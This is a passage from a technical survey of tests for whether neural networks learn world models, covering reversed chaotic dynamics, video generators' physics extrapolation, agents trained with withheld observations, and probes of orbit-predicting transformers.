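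The generator must also be stable, meaning that internal states near a certain bounded set are drawn towards that set. The theorem rules out any such generator with finitely many dimensions, a smooth (twice continuously differentiable) law of motion, and a continuous readout. This result holds for the Lorenz attractor and for any other motion that meets two conditions. First, the motion must be chaotic in the sense of having positive entropy, so that it keeps producing new information at a steady rate. Second, over a part of the attractor that the motion keeps revisiting, the nearby points whose futures converge with that of a given point must be scattered like dust, with no two joined by a continuous piece of the attractor.

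The proof assumes that such a generator exists and derives a contradiction. Because the generator is chaotic, it has connected sheets of states whose pasts converge, and because it is stable, these sheets lie within the attracting set. The generator runs the Lorenz system backwards, so the readout maps each sheet to Lorenz states whose futures converge. For each sheet, these Lorenz states lie in a totally disconnected set, meaning one whose only connected pieces are single points. A continuous function maps connected sets to connected sets, so the readout must send the whole sheet to one point. A theorem by Ledrappier and Young implies that an output that is constant on every sheet has zero entropy, which contradicts the positive entropy of the Lorenz motion.

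The argument does not apply to periodic motion. For example, a point can circle at constant speed while its distance r from the centre obeys dr/dt = 1 − r, which pulls it towards a circle of radius 1. Reversing the direction of travel does not affect the pull, so the backward motion is just as stable. The pull and the motion cannot be separated like this for the Lorenz attractor, whose layers lie extremely close together.

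The theorem concerns exact motion that continues forever, so a network may still approximate the reversed trajectory for some time. Lu cautions that finite simulations cannot establish long-run stability, even for the forward network. The figures come from a single random seed, so they illustrate the theorem but do not measure how often reversed networks fail.

Good one-step predictions on a reversed chaotic signal are weak evidence that a network has learned dynamics that can generate the signal, because output errors don't build up. But failure in a long reversed rollout is also weak evidence against a world model, because even a network that had learned the Lorenz equations perfectly would be unstable when it ran them backwards.

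### Reversed clips and video models

Real video includes friction, spills and breakages, so a model that has learned how such events unfold should assign low probability to many reversed clips. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 video generators on 1,232 real clips. These generators learn to remove noise from video, and a larger error in doing so roughly means that the model assigns the clip a lower probability. Xie and colleagues added the same noise to each clip and its reversal, then counted how often the reversal gave the larger error. The models' averages ranged from 41% to 59%, where guessing gives 50%. People identified the reversed clip 79% of the time, with undecided answers counted as half right. On films of physics experiments, the best model reached 77% and people 92%.

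The model HunyuanVideo scored only 26% on 500 everyday clips. A model with no information about direction would score close to 50%, so HunyuanVideo's error must respond to something else that reversal changes. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, document a similar problem in V-JEPA 2, a network that predicts an abstract summary of missing video instead of its pixels. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, and then made it stop or continue. Stopping produced the larger average error in both settings, although it is the correct outcome on the platform, so the error depended on the type of motion and not on whether the motion was possible.

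Xie and colleagues tried to remove such influences by comparing clips that show a visible cause and effect with clips that don't but contain similar amounts of motion. People scored 85% on the causal clips and 76% on the others. LTX-Video 2B, the model with the highest overall score, scored 58% on both, so its preference for forward video probably has little to do with cause and effect. Wan 2.1 14B scored 55% on the causal clips and 49% on the others.

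Some clips don't show which way time is running. Xie and colleagues give the example of Newton's cradle, a row of swinging steel balls that looks almost the same in both directions. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025), a benchmark for models that answer questions about video, excludes back-and-forth motion for this reason. People also tend to answer "forwards". Before that filtering, they misjudged 39% of the reversed clips and 9% of the forward ones.

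Reversing a clip can also show whether a network detects the direction of movement in its input. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) froze several video networks and trained a small classifier on each to name the action in a clip. When reversing a clip changed the answer, the classifiers trained on V-JEPA networks were the most likely to switch to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling. *DisMo* (2025), however, reports that V-JEPA's activations do not separate forward from reversed clips, even for irreversible actions such as diving into a pool. The disagreement may come from the methods, because *DisMo* used a two-dimensional map of the activations, which can hide a difference that a trained classifier can use.

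Generating reversed motion is again a separate ability. In *Can Video Diffusion Models Predict Past Frames?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) swapped the first and last frames of a video of a walking dog and asked a video generator to fill in the dog walking backwards. The generator matched both frames, but between them it turned the dog round and had it walk forwards to the other position. After training on videos in both directions, it made the dog walk backwards without turning. No law of motion prevents a dog from walking backwards, so the first result suggests a habit learned from the training videos more than knowledge of physics.

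## Agents whose observations are withheld, inverted or replaced

The networks in the time-reversal tests only predicted or classified motion. An agent receives an observation at each step and chooses an action, which affects what it observes next. Because it outputs actions rather than forecasts, a tester has to infer from its behaviour whether it predicts anything. If the agent keeps doing well while the tester withholds its observations, it must be relying on something it has stored.

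A recurrent network can store information in two places. One is its hidden state, the numbers it carries from one step to the next, and the other is its weights. It updates the hidden state at every step:

new h = f(hW + xB).

Here h is the hidden state, x is the new input, f is a fixed function, and W and B are weights. After training, the weights stay the same, while the hidden state is usually reset for each run. When a ball rolls behind a wall, for example, h may contain its last position and velocity, and W determines how the position changes after that. The network needs both to follow the hidden ball, but erasing h removes only the memory of that ball and leaves the learned dynamics in the weights.

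### Learning to act with most observations missing

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, asked whether an agent would learn to predict if it had to act with most of its observations missing. They built the agent from two small networks. One, the policy, chooses an action from the current observation. The other, the model, takes the latest observation and action and outputs a substitute for the next observation. At each step the policy receives

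- the true observation, with probability p, or
- the model's output, with probability 1 − p.

The policy receives no label showing whether its input is a true observation or the model's output. The model uses the same input to make its next prediction, so a true observation corrects the model, and between true observations the model runs on its own output, as in a rollout. With p = 10%, a true observation arrives every ten steps on average, but about one in eight is followed by at least 20 steps without another.

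Freeman and colleagues called this method observational dropout. Training tested many slightly different sets of weights for both networks and shifted the weights towards those that earned more reward in the true environment. It never compared the model's output with the true observation, so if the model learned to predict, it was only because predictions helped the policy.

The main task was to swing up a pole that hangs from a cart and then balance it, using only pushes on the cart. The agent still managed this most of the time with p = 10%, and about half of the time with p = 5%.

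Freeman's policy could have raised the pole without a world model. If the pole always starts in the same position, the same series of pushes will always raise it, so a memorised routine would also work without observations. The policy had no memory of its own, but it could have used the model's output as a clock to tell which push came next. Freeman and colleagues kept the policy small to make this less likely. They also discarded it and trained a new policy entirely inside the learned model, much as Ha and Schmidhuber had done in their "dream", then ran the new policy in the true environment. If the model had been only a clock, a policy trained inside it would have been useless there.

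The best models were trained with p, the probability that the agent sees the true observation at each step, between about 3% and 5%. Some of the policies trained inside these models could swing up the true pole and balance it briefly. When p was high, the original policy could manage on true observations alone, so the model never learned the dynamics. Freeman and colleagues also trained models of the same size directly on prediction, and policies trained inside those were worse. Making the directly trained models ten times wider removed the difference.

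The learned models were only partly right. In one of them, the pole balanced at a tilt. Freeman and colleagues explain that an occasional true observation is enough to keep a pole balanced, so the model only had to learn the swing, which is harder. But a fixed routine could handle the swing, so the test with a new policy is more informative than the original scores.

The learned models had similar gaps in two other tasks. In a grid where the agent collected apples and avoided fires, everything in view should shift left when the agent moves right. A typical model predicted the correct shift when the agent moved right or down, but not when it moved in the other directions. Models with a less suitable architecture gave outputs with no readable relation to the next view, yet their policies scored almost as well, so these models may have been passing information to the policies in a private code.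 In a car-racing game, the agent could still drive with 70% of the frames withheld. Its model predicted small movements relative to the track and upcoming bends, but tended to ignore the car's forward motion. After a long gap between frames, it once predicted a bend that did not exist, and the error lasted until it received a true frame.

### Why a wrong model can be good enough

Freeman and colleagues use a simpler task to explain why such errors may do little harm. Suppose the pole is already almost upright and the cart is heavy. For a pole one metre long, the angle θ from the vertical then roughly obeys

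d²θ/dt² = 9.8θ + u,

where u is the effect of the agent's push. Without a push, the pole accelerates away from the vertical.

Suppose an agent's model has gravity at twice its true strength, 19.6θ instead of 9.8θ. The rule u = −25θ − 5dθ/dt brings the pole upright in that model, and it also works on the true pole, where it gives d²θ/dt² = −15.2θ − 5dθ/dt. If the model instead has no gravity, the rule u = −5θ − 5dθ/dt works in the model, but on the true pole it gives d²θ/dt² = 4.8θ − 5dθ/dt, and the pole falls. Freeman and colleagues found that even models with random coefficients often led to rules that balanced the true pole. Success at balancing is therefore weak evidence of how accurate an agent's model of gravity is.

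In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated performance from prediction more directly. They trained agents in two text environments to predict their next observation. Some agents trained on mismatched targets, which made their predictions 15.3% to 61.6% less accurate than training on the true ones, but these agents still performed substantially better than before training. The trained agents considered more possible actions and got stuck in loops less often, so part of the benefit came from something other than a better world model.

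Researchers have also withheld inputs to make explicitly trained world models more robust. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) describes training with random parts of the input missing. On six navigation and driving tasks, the final scores were similar or slightly higher and varied less.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a diverse enough set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that a tester can extract the model from the agent's choices. Cifuentes (2026) extends the proof to agents that choose at random and observe only part of their environment, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

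The method works by changing the goal. Suppose a robot's push opens a door with some unknown probability. The tester offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can press button A and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or press button B and then have it open more than k times. A competent robot will press B when k is low and A when k is high. If it switches at about k = 70, it is acting as if the door opens about 70% of the time. If the robot's choices are partly random, it will only press one button more often than the other, but the value of k at which its preference changes still gives an estimate.

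The proof requires near-optimal performance on many goals of this kind. The cart-pole agent had only one goal, so the theorem does not apply to it, and the agent's partly wrong model is not a counterexample.

### A ball behind a screen

*Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables* (Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri, 2022) studies a task that a network can solve with or without following a hidden object. A ball crosses a frame at constant speed and may bounce once off the top or bottom wall. After about 1.2 seconds it disappears behind a large rectangle, and about 0.9 seconds later it reaches the far edge, where the player has to intercept it with a paddle.

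A player can mentally follow the ball from moment to moment, or calculate its end point as soon as it disappears, without working out the positions in between. Suppose the frame is 20 units high, and the ball disappears at a height of 15 on course to rise by another 10. Without the top wall it would end at 25, but it bounces off the wall at 20 and ends at 40 − 25 = 15.

Rajalingham and colleagues trained several hundred recurrent networks, most with only 10 or 20 units, on up to 212,480 different trajectories. Every network had to output the correct final paddle position, but the additional requirements differed:

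- One class had no other task.
- Another also had to output the ball's position while it was visible.
- The remaining two had to output its position throughout. One used the same outputs for the visible and hidden parts, and the other used separate ones.

The networks that had no other task also learned to intercept the ball, so good performance behind the screen was not enough to tell which method a network used. The pattern of errors was more informative. Twelve people and two monkeys played the same 200 trajectories, and mostly found the same ones difficult. The correlation between the monkeys' errors and the people's was 0.89 after correction for noise, compared with 0.95 between people.

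For each network, the researchers then measured how accurately a weighted sum of its hidden state recovered the position of the hidden ball. This accuracy explained 36% of the variation in how closely the networks' errors resembled people's, and 39% for monkeys. How well the networks performed the task explained 1% or less. Tracking tends to make the hidden state change slowly and smoothly, so Rajalingham and colleagues also trained networks to change this way without tracking the ball. These networks resembled people more than networks trained on the paddle position alone, but less than those that tracked the ball.

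The hidden states also encoded the ball's velocity, although no network had to output it. Once the ball was out of sight, the network could no longer get the velocity from its input and had to carry it in its hidden state. The velocity became easier to recover after the ball disappeared, and the networks trained to track the ball encoded it more strongly. These networks appear to have both parts of a world model, a state and a rule that updates it.

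*Modeling Human Eye Movements with Neural Networks in a Maze-Solving Task* (2022) similarly found that a recurrent network trained to simulate a ball moving through a maze produced more human-like eye movements than one trained only to solve the maze.

In *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri (2025) then recorded 1,889 neurons in two monkeys playing the ball game. A single weighted sum of the neurons' activity recovered the ball's position both before and after it disappeared. Networks trained to track the hidden ball matched the structure of this activity better than the other networks did. But about a quarter of a second after the ball started moving, the monkeys' neurons contained information about where it would end up, and none of the networks predicted the end point that early. The monkeys may therefore have combined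 a quick estimate of the end point with tracking, although recordings alone cannot establish that they used either.

### Inverting the input for 15 steps

When an observation is withheld, the network has only its stored information to use. An inverted observation gives it new information that contradicts what is stored. In *Same World, Differently Given*, Pae (2026) inverted part of an agent's input for short periods and looked for traces that lasted after the input returned to normal.

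The agent moves around a grid of 23 columns and 7 rows in which every cell has a fixed average value. It reads the eight cells around it, with random noise that decreases from left to right. It receives no external reward and learns from its errors in predicting the next reading. Nothing in the grid moves by itself, so the agent can learn a map of values and noise but no law of motion.

Its network has a hidden state of 12 numbers that changes unusually slowly and, in the main experiment, carries over from one episode to the next. The network encodes each reading as 16 numbers, and the slow state sets a multiplier and an offset for each of these. The same reading can therefore affect the network differently depending on what came before. A small additional network sets the slow state's update rate, between 3% and 30% per step.

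Each inversion was a 15-step distortion that made the cells on the left look less noisy and those on the right noisier, without changing the grid itself. Each run had three blocks of 50 episodes. In the main condition, the first and third blocks had identical conditions, and only the middle block contained inversions. These occurred four times in each 300-step episode, affecting a fifth of the steps in that block. Pae carried out 30 such runs, starting from five trained networks.

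Between the first and third blocks, five of the 16 multipliers each changed in a consistent direction in at least 25 of the 30 runs. That is far more agreement between runs than chance would produce. But this count covers only the runs with inversions, and the slow state and the multipliers kept training throughout, so continued training might have caused the same changes without any inversion.

The analysis of the update rate includes runs without inversions. The rate fell by a median of 0.044 when the middle block contained inversions and by 0.003 when no block did. After accounting for several runs sharing each initial network, Pae estimated the difference at 0.028 (95% confidence interval −0.003 to 0.058, p = 0.075). Pae treats this as a consistent trend, not a confirmed effect. Five initial networks are too few to settle the question, and in some runs the rate was stuck at its upper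 limit, where it could not reflect the agent's history.

The agent moved around the grid much as it had before the inversions. Pae had frozen the part of the network that chooses actions, so a large change was unlikely.

A clearer trace could still be in either the slow hidden state, as a memory of the inversions, or the weights, which training was still changing. Freezing all the weights before the middle block would distinguish the two. A lasting trace would not necessarily be a mistake. Pae notes that an ideal estimator's response should depend on its current beliefs about the world, not on how it formed them, but an agent that has encountered distorted readings may have good reason to rely on its readings less, just as the Kalman gain falls when readings become noisier.

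Pae's measurements don't show whether the agent's predictions followed the inverted readings or the learned map during those 15 steps, so they can't be used to calculate an input weight. The experiment provides more evidence about the effects that remain after an inversion than about how the network resolved the conflict.

### Erasing a walking robot's memory

A tester can also replace the hidden state and leave the observations unchanged. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, using a network that makes a simulated humanoid robot walk. Its hidden state has 3,609 numbers, each labelled after a neuron in a fruit fly's nervous system. Fifty times a second, the network receives the direction of gravity, the body's rotation, the angles and speeds of the joints, the movement command and its own previous output. It outputs 15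 numbers that set target angles for the legs and waist. A separate branch processes a depth image, which normally shows how far away surfaces are.

Guan and colleagues tested the robot on seven terrains at three speeds. A run counted as a success if the robot stayed up for 12 seconds and covered at least 70% of the commanded distance. When the robot started facing straight ahead, it succeeded in 19 of 21 runs. When Guan and colleagues repeated these runs but set the main hidden state to zero before every step, all 21 failed within 1.3 seconds.

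They also took 252 recorded moments from the normal runs, replaced one source of information at a time, and measured the largest resulting change in any of the 15 outputs. Each substitution affected only a single calculation, not the robot's later movement.

| What they replaced | Replacement | Median change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Main hidden state | Zero | 2.44 |
| Body readings and command | Zero | 1.51 |
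| Depth image | Three artificial images | 0 |
| Hidden state of the depth branch | Zero | 0 |

The first median excludes the starting moments, when the hidden state is already zero. The controller multiplies each output by 0.25 to get the change in a joint's target angle, so 2.44 corresponds to about 0.6 radians, or 35 degrees.

The results for depth were zero because the depth branch's output was exactly zero at all 37,785 steps of the normal runs. The branch was inactive whatever the image showed, so the zeros are not evidence that the network was responding to an unreliable sensor, which could justify an input weight of zero. The robot had also received the same blank depth image in every run. Guan and colleagues could not tell why the branch was inactive because they had no training records.

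The other two values do not show that the robot relies more on memory than on its body readings. Setting 3,609 hidden numbers to zero and setting 82 inputs to zero are changes that differ in size, and neither has a matched control. Guan and colleagues also didn't test how long the robot would keep walking without its body readings, so there is no equivalent of the blindness test.

Even the falls are harder to interpret than they seem. The network updates its hidden state by the rule

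new h = (1 − α)h + α f(hW + uB + b),

where u is the processed input, b a set of constants, and α a number between 0.15 and 0.71 that differs from unit to unit. Suppose the input is constant and the units do not affect one another. Over many steps, h then rises to the full value f(uB + b). If the tester resets h before every step, it never rises above α times that value, or 15% to 71% of it. The reset therefore weakens the signal to the joints as well as erasing the past, and the robot might fall for that reason alone. A better control would insert a hidden state recorded at another point in the stride, which would have a normal size but the wrong content.

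If the robot does need its memory, the hidden state may hold an estimate of the body's speed, which is not among the inputs. Such an estimate would be part of a world model. Or the hidden state may only keep track of which leg moves next in a memorised rhythm. A reset erases both, so it cannot tell them apart. A tester could instead look for the part of the hidden state that follows the body's speed and change only that part. If the network uses a speed estimate, the robot should adjust its next step as if someone had pushed it.

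## Moving balls outside the range of training speeds

A ball that rolls without friction keeps its speed. A video generator that has learned this only has to estimate the speed from the first few frames and keep the ball moving at that speed, however slow or fast it is. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained generators on balls moving within one range of speeds, then tested them on speeds outside that range. The generated balls tended to drift towards speeds from the training data, and in one test some of them reversed direction.

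If a generator has learned that speed stays constant, its input and its learned dynamics imply the same output at every speed. They conflict only if it has also learned which speeds are likely. For a ball moving at a speed outside the training range, the input then implies the speed shown, while the learned dynamics imply a speed close to the nearest one in the training data.

### How the generators work and how to measure their errors

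Kang and colleagues simulated a two-dimensional world, 10 units wide and 10 high, with three kinds of motion. In the first, a ball moves horizontally at constant speed. In the second, two balls collide head-on without losing energy. In the third, a ball with some horizontal speed falls under gravity. All balls have the same density, so their size determines their mass. In training, the radii ranged from 0.7 to 1.5 units and the speeds from 1 to 4 units per second. Each video has 32 frames, a tenth of a second apart. The generator receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out the velocity, and produces the rest.

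These are diffusion models, like the generators in the *YoCausal* tests, and they learn to remove random noise from videos. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the three given frames, until a clean video remains. (The network works on a compressed version of the video, which a separate network turns back into pictures.) The network removes the noise from all the frames together, so this is not a rollout, and nothing in the procedure forces it to work out each frame from the one before.

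A program measures the ball's velocity by averaging the positions of the pixels in its colour to find its centre, then taking the centre's change in position between frames. The error is the average absolute difference from the simulator's velocity. For constant speed, even the simulator's own videos have an error of 0.0099, because pixels give the position only approximately. Compressing and restoring those videos raises the error to 0.0105, so compression does not explain why the generators get the speed wrong.

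### More data and larger networks

Within the training range, the generators were almost perfect. For a ball moving at constant speed, the smallest network (22.5 million weights) had an error of 0.022 after training on 30,000 videos, and a network with 310 million weights had an error of 0.012 after training on 3 million.

The test balls outside the range moved at 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6 units per second, had an unfamiliar size, or both. The network with 310 million weights had an error of 0.427 on these balls, about 35 times its error inside the range. More data did not reliably help. A network with 89.5 million weights had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. A still larger network, with 456 million weights, did no better. Errors for collisions and falling balls were also at least roughly ten times as large outside the range as inside it.

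Scale helped much more when the test recombined familiar things. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which makes 70 possible combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing and asked ten people to judge whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics. When the largest network had trained on 6 combinations, people rejected 67% of its videos of the test combinations. This fell to 18% after training on 30 combinations and 10% after 60. Kang and colleagues conclude that varied combinations matter more than the amount of data. But every combination came with 100,000 videos, so the amount of data also rose tenfold, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. The judges also assessed only whether a video looked plausible, so one with the wrong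 outcome could pass.

### Removing speeds from the training data

Leaving out some training cases is a standard way to find out whether a network depends on them. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) applied this test to language models on five kinds of mathematical problem, including addition. Removing problems similar to a test problem from the training data should make a model fail the test problem if it relies on those cases, but not if it has learned the rule. The models did worse without the similar problems, and the researchers called this behaviour case-based reasoning.

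Kang and colleagues also left gaps in the range of training speeds. In one training set, balls moved at either 1.0 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4.0 units per second. When the generator then received three frames of a ball moving at a speed within the gap, it tended to make the ball speed up or slow down towards one of the two training ranges. With a narrower gap, most balls kept the right speed. Adding back part of the missing range also helped, even though the total number of videos stayed the same.

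For its collision test, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* removed square patches from the range of the two balls' speed combinations in the training data. Errors inside a patch stayed about as small as on familiar combinations, as long as training data surrounded the patch. According to the project page, this held even for a very large patch. Errors were large for combinations beyond the outer edge of the training data.

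The good results inside the patches are weak evidence that the generator learned the law of collisions. If balls of mass m₁ and m₂ meet at velocities v₁ and v₂, the first ball leaves at

v₁′ = ((m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

For given masses, this is a weighted sum of the two incoming velocities, so a network could get exactly the right answer by averaging the outcomes of training collisions on opposite sides of the patch. When the patch lies in the interior, each ball's speed also occurs elsewhere in the training data, and only the combination of speeds is new. Averaging would also work for a single ball, but across the wide gap the generator moved towards one side instead.

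### The ball that turns round

In the mirrored-training test, Kang and colleagues tried to mislead the generator. They trained one generator on videos of balls moving left to right at 2.5 to 4.0 units per second, and a second on the same videos plus their mirror images, in which the balls move right to left. Both then had to continue videos of slower balls, moving at 1.0 to 2.5 units per second.

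The first generator always kept the ball moving to the right but tended to make it too fast. The second sometimes reversed it: a slow ball that moved from left to right in the given frames suddenly moved from right to left in the generated ones. The mirrored videos obey the same physical law as the originals, so training on them should not have made a generator that had learned the law less accurate.

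Kang and colleagues suggest that the generator took a mirrored video as the closest match for the slow ball, but a mirrored video is not the closest in velocity. With rightward motion as positive, a ball at +1.0 is 1.5 away from the nearest original, at +2.5, and 3.5 away from the nearest mirror image, at −2.5. The given frames should also be clear enough to show the ball's direction. At 1.0 unit per second, the ball moves 0.2 units between the first and third frames, which is about 2.6 pixels if the 128-pixel picture covers the whole world. A mirrored video could still be a better match in some other respect, such as where the ball starts. Alternatively, the generator may match cases only loosely, so that its initial random noise sometimes leads it to a poor match.

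The reversals also affect the input weight. Kang and colleagues plotted the individual output speeds but did not list them, so what follows is arithmetic on their reported ranges and not a result of theirs. For a ball shown at +1.0, the input implies +1.0 and the nearest training speed is +2.5. An output of +2.5 gives w = 0. A reversed ball at −2.5 gives

w = (−2.5 − 2.5)/(1.0 − 2.5) ≈ 3.3,

which is far outside the range from 0 to 1. If one ball in ten reversed like this and the other nine moved at +2.5, the average w would be 0.33. That looks like a moderate influence of the input, although not one ball kept its speed.

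### Colour, size, velocity and shape

Kang and colleagues compared four properties of the moving object, two at a time, to see which ones determine similarity if a generator relies on similar training cases. In each training set, the two properties varied together, and the test then combined them differently. The table gives four of these comparisons.

| Properties in conflict | Trained on | Given frames show | Generated frames show |
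|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Red balls, blue squares | Blue ball | Blue square |
| Velocity and shape | Slow balls, fast squares | Fast ball | Fast square |
| Colour and size | Small red balls, large blue balls | Large red ball | Smaller red ball |
| Colour and velocity | Slow red balls, fast blue balls | Slow blue ball | Much faster blue ball |

The generator changed the shape immediately after the given frames. When colour and shape conflicted, it did this in all 1,400 test cases. It also changed shape rather than size. It usually kept both size and velocity, with a slight preference for size at extreme values. From these comparisons, Kang and colleagues derive the order colour, size, velocity, shape, in which the generator keeps the earlier property and changes the later one.

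The evidence is not equally strong for every step in this order. When colour and size took only two extreme values each, the size changed in all 202 test cases, but over a continuous range of sizes it shifted only slightly. The change in velocity is the most relevant to learned dynamics, because colour has no effect on how a ball moves. The slow blue ball had a familiar colour and speed, and the given frames showed its speed directly, but the generator still made it move as blue balls had moved in training. When Kang and colleagues repeated the colour tests with red balls only, the generator kept the right size and speed even in extreme cases. The errors therefore came from the conflict with colour, not from the difficulty of the sizes and speeds themselves.

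The order probably depends more on how many pixels change than on physics. Changing a ball's colour alters every pixel in it, whereas turning the ball into a square mainly alters the corners. Kang and colleagues propose that the generator keeps whichever attribute would require the most pixel changes to alter. To test this, they repeated the comparison of colour and shape with a blue ball and a red ring. Turning a red ring into a red ball means filling in its whole centre, so keeping the colour now also requires changing many pixels. As the hypothesis predicts, the generator no longer always kept the colour. It turned some red rings into red balls and others into blue rings. The order stayed the same with a different compression network, which makes it less likely to be an accident of that component.

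### How far imitation explains the results

Kang and colleagues conclude that their generators imitate the closest training example and have not abstracted general rules. The mirrored videos, the colour tests and a collision failure they report are good evidence that training cases can override what the given frames show. In the collision failure, the training data contained no red ball bouncing, and the generator sometimes made a red ball vanish after a collision, as if it were continuing a case without such a ball.

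But pure imitation would probably have produced larger errors in the main test. If the test speeds were spread evenly over their two ranges, a generator that always chose the nearest training speed would be wrong by an average of 0.6 for the slow balls and 1.25 for the fast ones, or about 1.0 overall. One of the three groups of test balls had familiar speeds and only unfamiliar sizes. If the groups were equally large and the generator made no errors on that one, the average error would still be about 0.7. Kang and colleagues' 310-million-parameter network had an error of 0.427, which would correspond to an input weight of roughly 0.4. This crude estimate suggests that the generators partly followed the speed they were shown.

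The drift towards training speeds has another possible explanation. A generator might have learned that balls keep their speed and, separately, that no ball moves more slowly than 2.5 units per second. It would then continue a ball shown at 1.0 at a steady 2.5, just as an imitator would. A precise enough measurement can override a Kalman filter's prior expectation, but no measurement can override an expectation that rules out low speeds altogether. The reversed balls are harder to explain this way, since +2.5 satisfies the same expectation and fits the given frames better. On either explanation, the generator has not learned that a ball keeps whatever speed it has.

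A more basic objection is that little in the training data required the generators to learn a general law. The videos showed only plain shapes on an empty background, and a single ball varied only in its size, speed and starting position. Kang and colleagues trained from scratch so that they would know exactly what data each generator had been trained on. They also took Stable Video Diffusion, which had already been trained on internet videos, and trained it further on balls at constant speed. Its errors were 0.051 inside the range and 0.908 outside it, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for a generator trained from scratch. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between internet videos and their simple scenes. However, the further training lasted 300,000 steps and may itself have narrowed the model to the speeds in the new data. The result therefore doesn't settle whether pretrained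 models can extrapolate, and in a later experiment some of them did, to pendulum lengths outside the range of their further training.

Further training might also help. In *PISA Experiments* (2025), Li, Michel and colleagues propose it, with a fairly small number of simulated videos, for general-purpose generators that depict free fall poorly. An improvement would fit both explanations, because the new videos could teach a model the law or give it closer cases to imitate.

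The generators may fail more because of how they use the speed than because they can't read it. Kang and colleagues gave a generator the initial state of a collision as numbers or as text, in addition to the frames. Neither helped within the training range. Outside it, the numbers made the errors slightly larger and the text made them much larger. They suspect that the extra inputs gave the generator more patterns from its training data to rely on.

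Not every model that learns from such videos fails in this way. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) introduces a model called LDR, which represents the objects' motion internally and calculates how it develops over time, instead of producing all the frames at once from noise. Although LDR trained only on videos within the range, it extrapolated far better on five physics tasks than the smallest of Kang and colleagues' network designs, and it was also much smaller and faster. The comparison is fairer than it sounds, since larger designs had not done reliably better outside the range. But LDR has the step from velocity to position built in, which is most of what a network needs to know about a ball at constant speed, while the standard generators had to learn that step from the videos.

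## Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Changing the input to a trained network shows what drives its current output. Vafa and colleagues instead asked whether their orbit-predicting network would use Newton's mechanics when learning a new task. Someone who knows the law of gravity can work out the forces on a planet from very few measurements. A network that has learned this law should also need only a few examples, and its predictions for the remaining cases should show what it has learned.

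The network was a transformer with 109 million weights. It trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a sun of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. It received the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. On new solar systems, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that repeats the last position. A hundred steps into a rollout, its error was still about 1,000 times smaller.

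### The inductive bias probe

A few examples are always compatible with many rules, so any learner has to favour some rules over others. This preference is its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tests whether a network's preference fits a postulated world model, which they define as a set of states and a function φ that maps each input x to its state φ(x). Like the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, this definition leaves out the rule for how states change.

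The probe is easiest to follow for a counter that moves along a line with five positions. The input is a list of moves, and the state is the position where the counter ends up. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both lead to position 2. The probe has four steps:

1. Toss a coin for each position to give it the label 0 or 1.
2. Take a copy of the trained network and continue its training on 100 labelled examples, which is known as fine-tuning.
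3. Have this copy label new lists of moves.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

Let m(x) be the label that a fine-tuned copy gives to input x. Two measures then summarise all the copies:

respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′) )

distinguishing state = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

Both measures are necessary. A network that labels every input 0 respects state perfectly but never distinguishes two states, while one that labels inputs at random distinguishes states without respecting them. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is a perfect score.

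On the five-position line, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although the move it rated most likely was always legal. For the board game Othello, the scores were 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so learning to predict Othello moves had not helped. The trained network tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. It scored 0.46 for distinguishing these boards, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. This makes sense because its original task only required knowing which moves could come next.

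An orbit's state consists of six numbers: the planet's position and velocity relative to the sun (two numbers each) and the two masses. Two inputs almost never have exactly the same state, so Vafa and colleagues adapted the probe. They replaced the labels with random weighted sums of the six numbers and compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state directly. Inputs that get similar outputs from the oracle should also get similar outputs from the network. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states, and different outputs for very similar ones.

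### The forces the network predicted

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet of our solar system, training it on the correct forces for 1% of the positions. Its predictions at the other positions were poor. The labels were sufficient for the task, because an oracle did well using only the two labelled points with the most similar states. This oracle relied on case-based generalization, but measured similarity by the true state.

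In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the network had to output only the strength of the force. Vafa and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on five random samples of its predictions. This method automatically searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. In the table, r is the distance to the sun, m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the sun's mass.

| Predictions | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
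|---|---|
| Oracle, all five samples | m₁m₂/r² |
| Network, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

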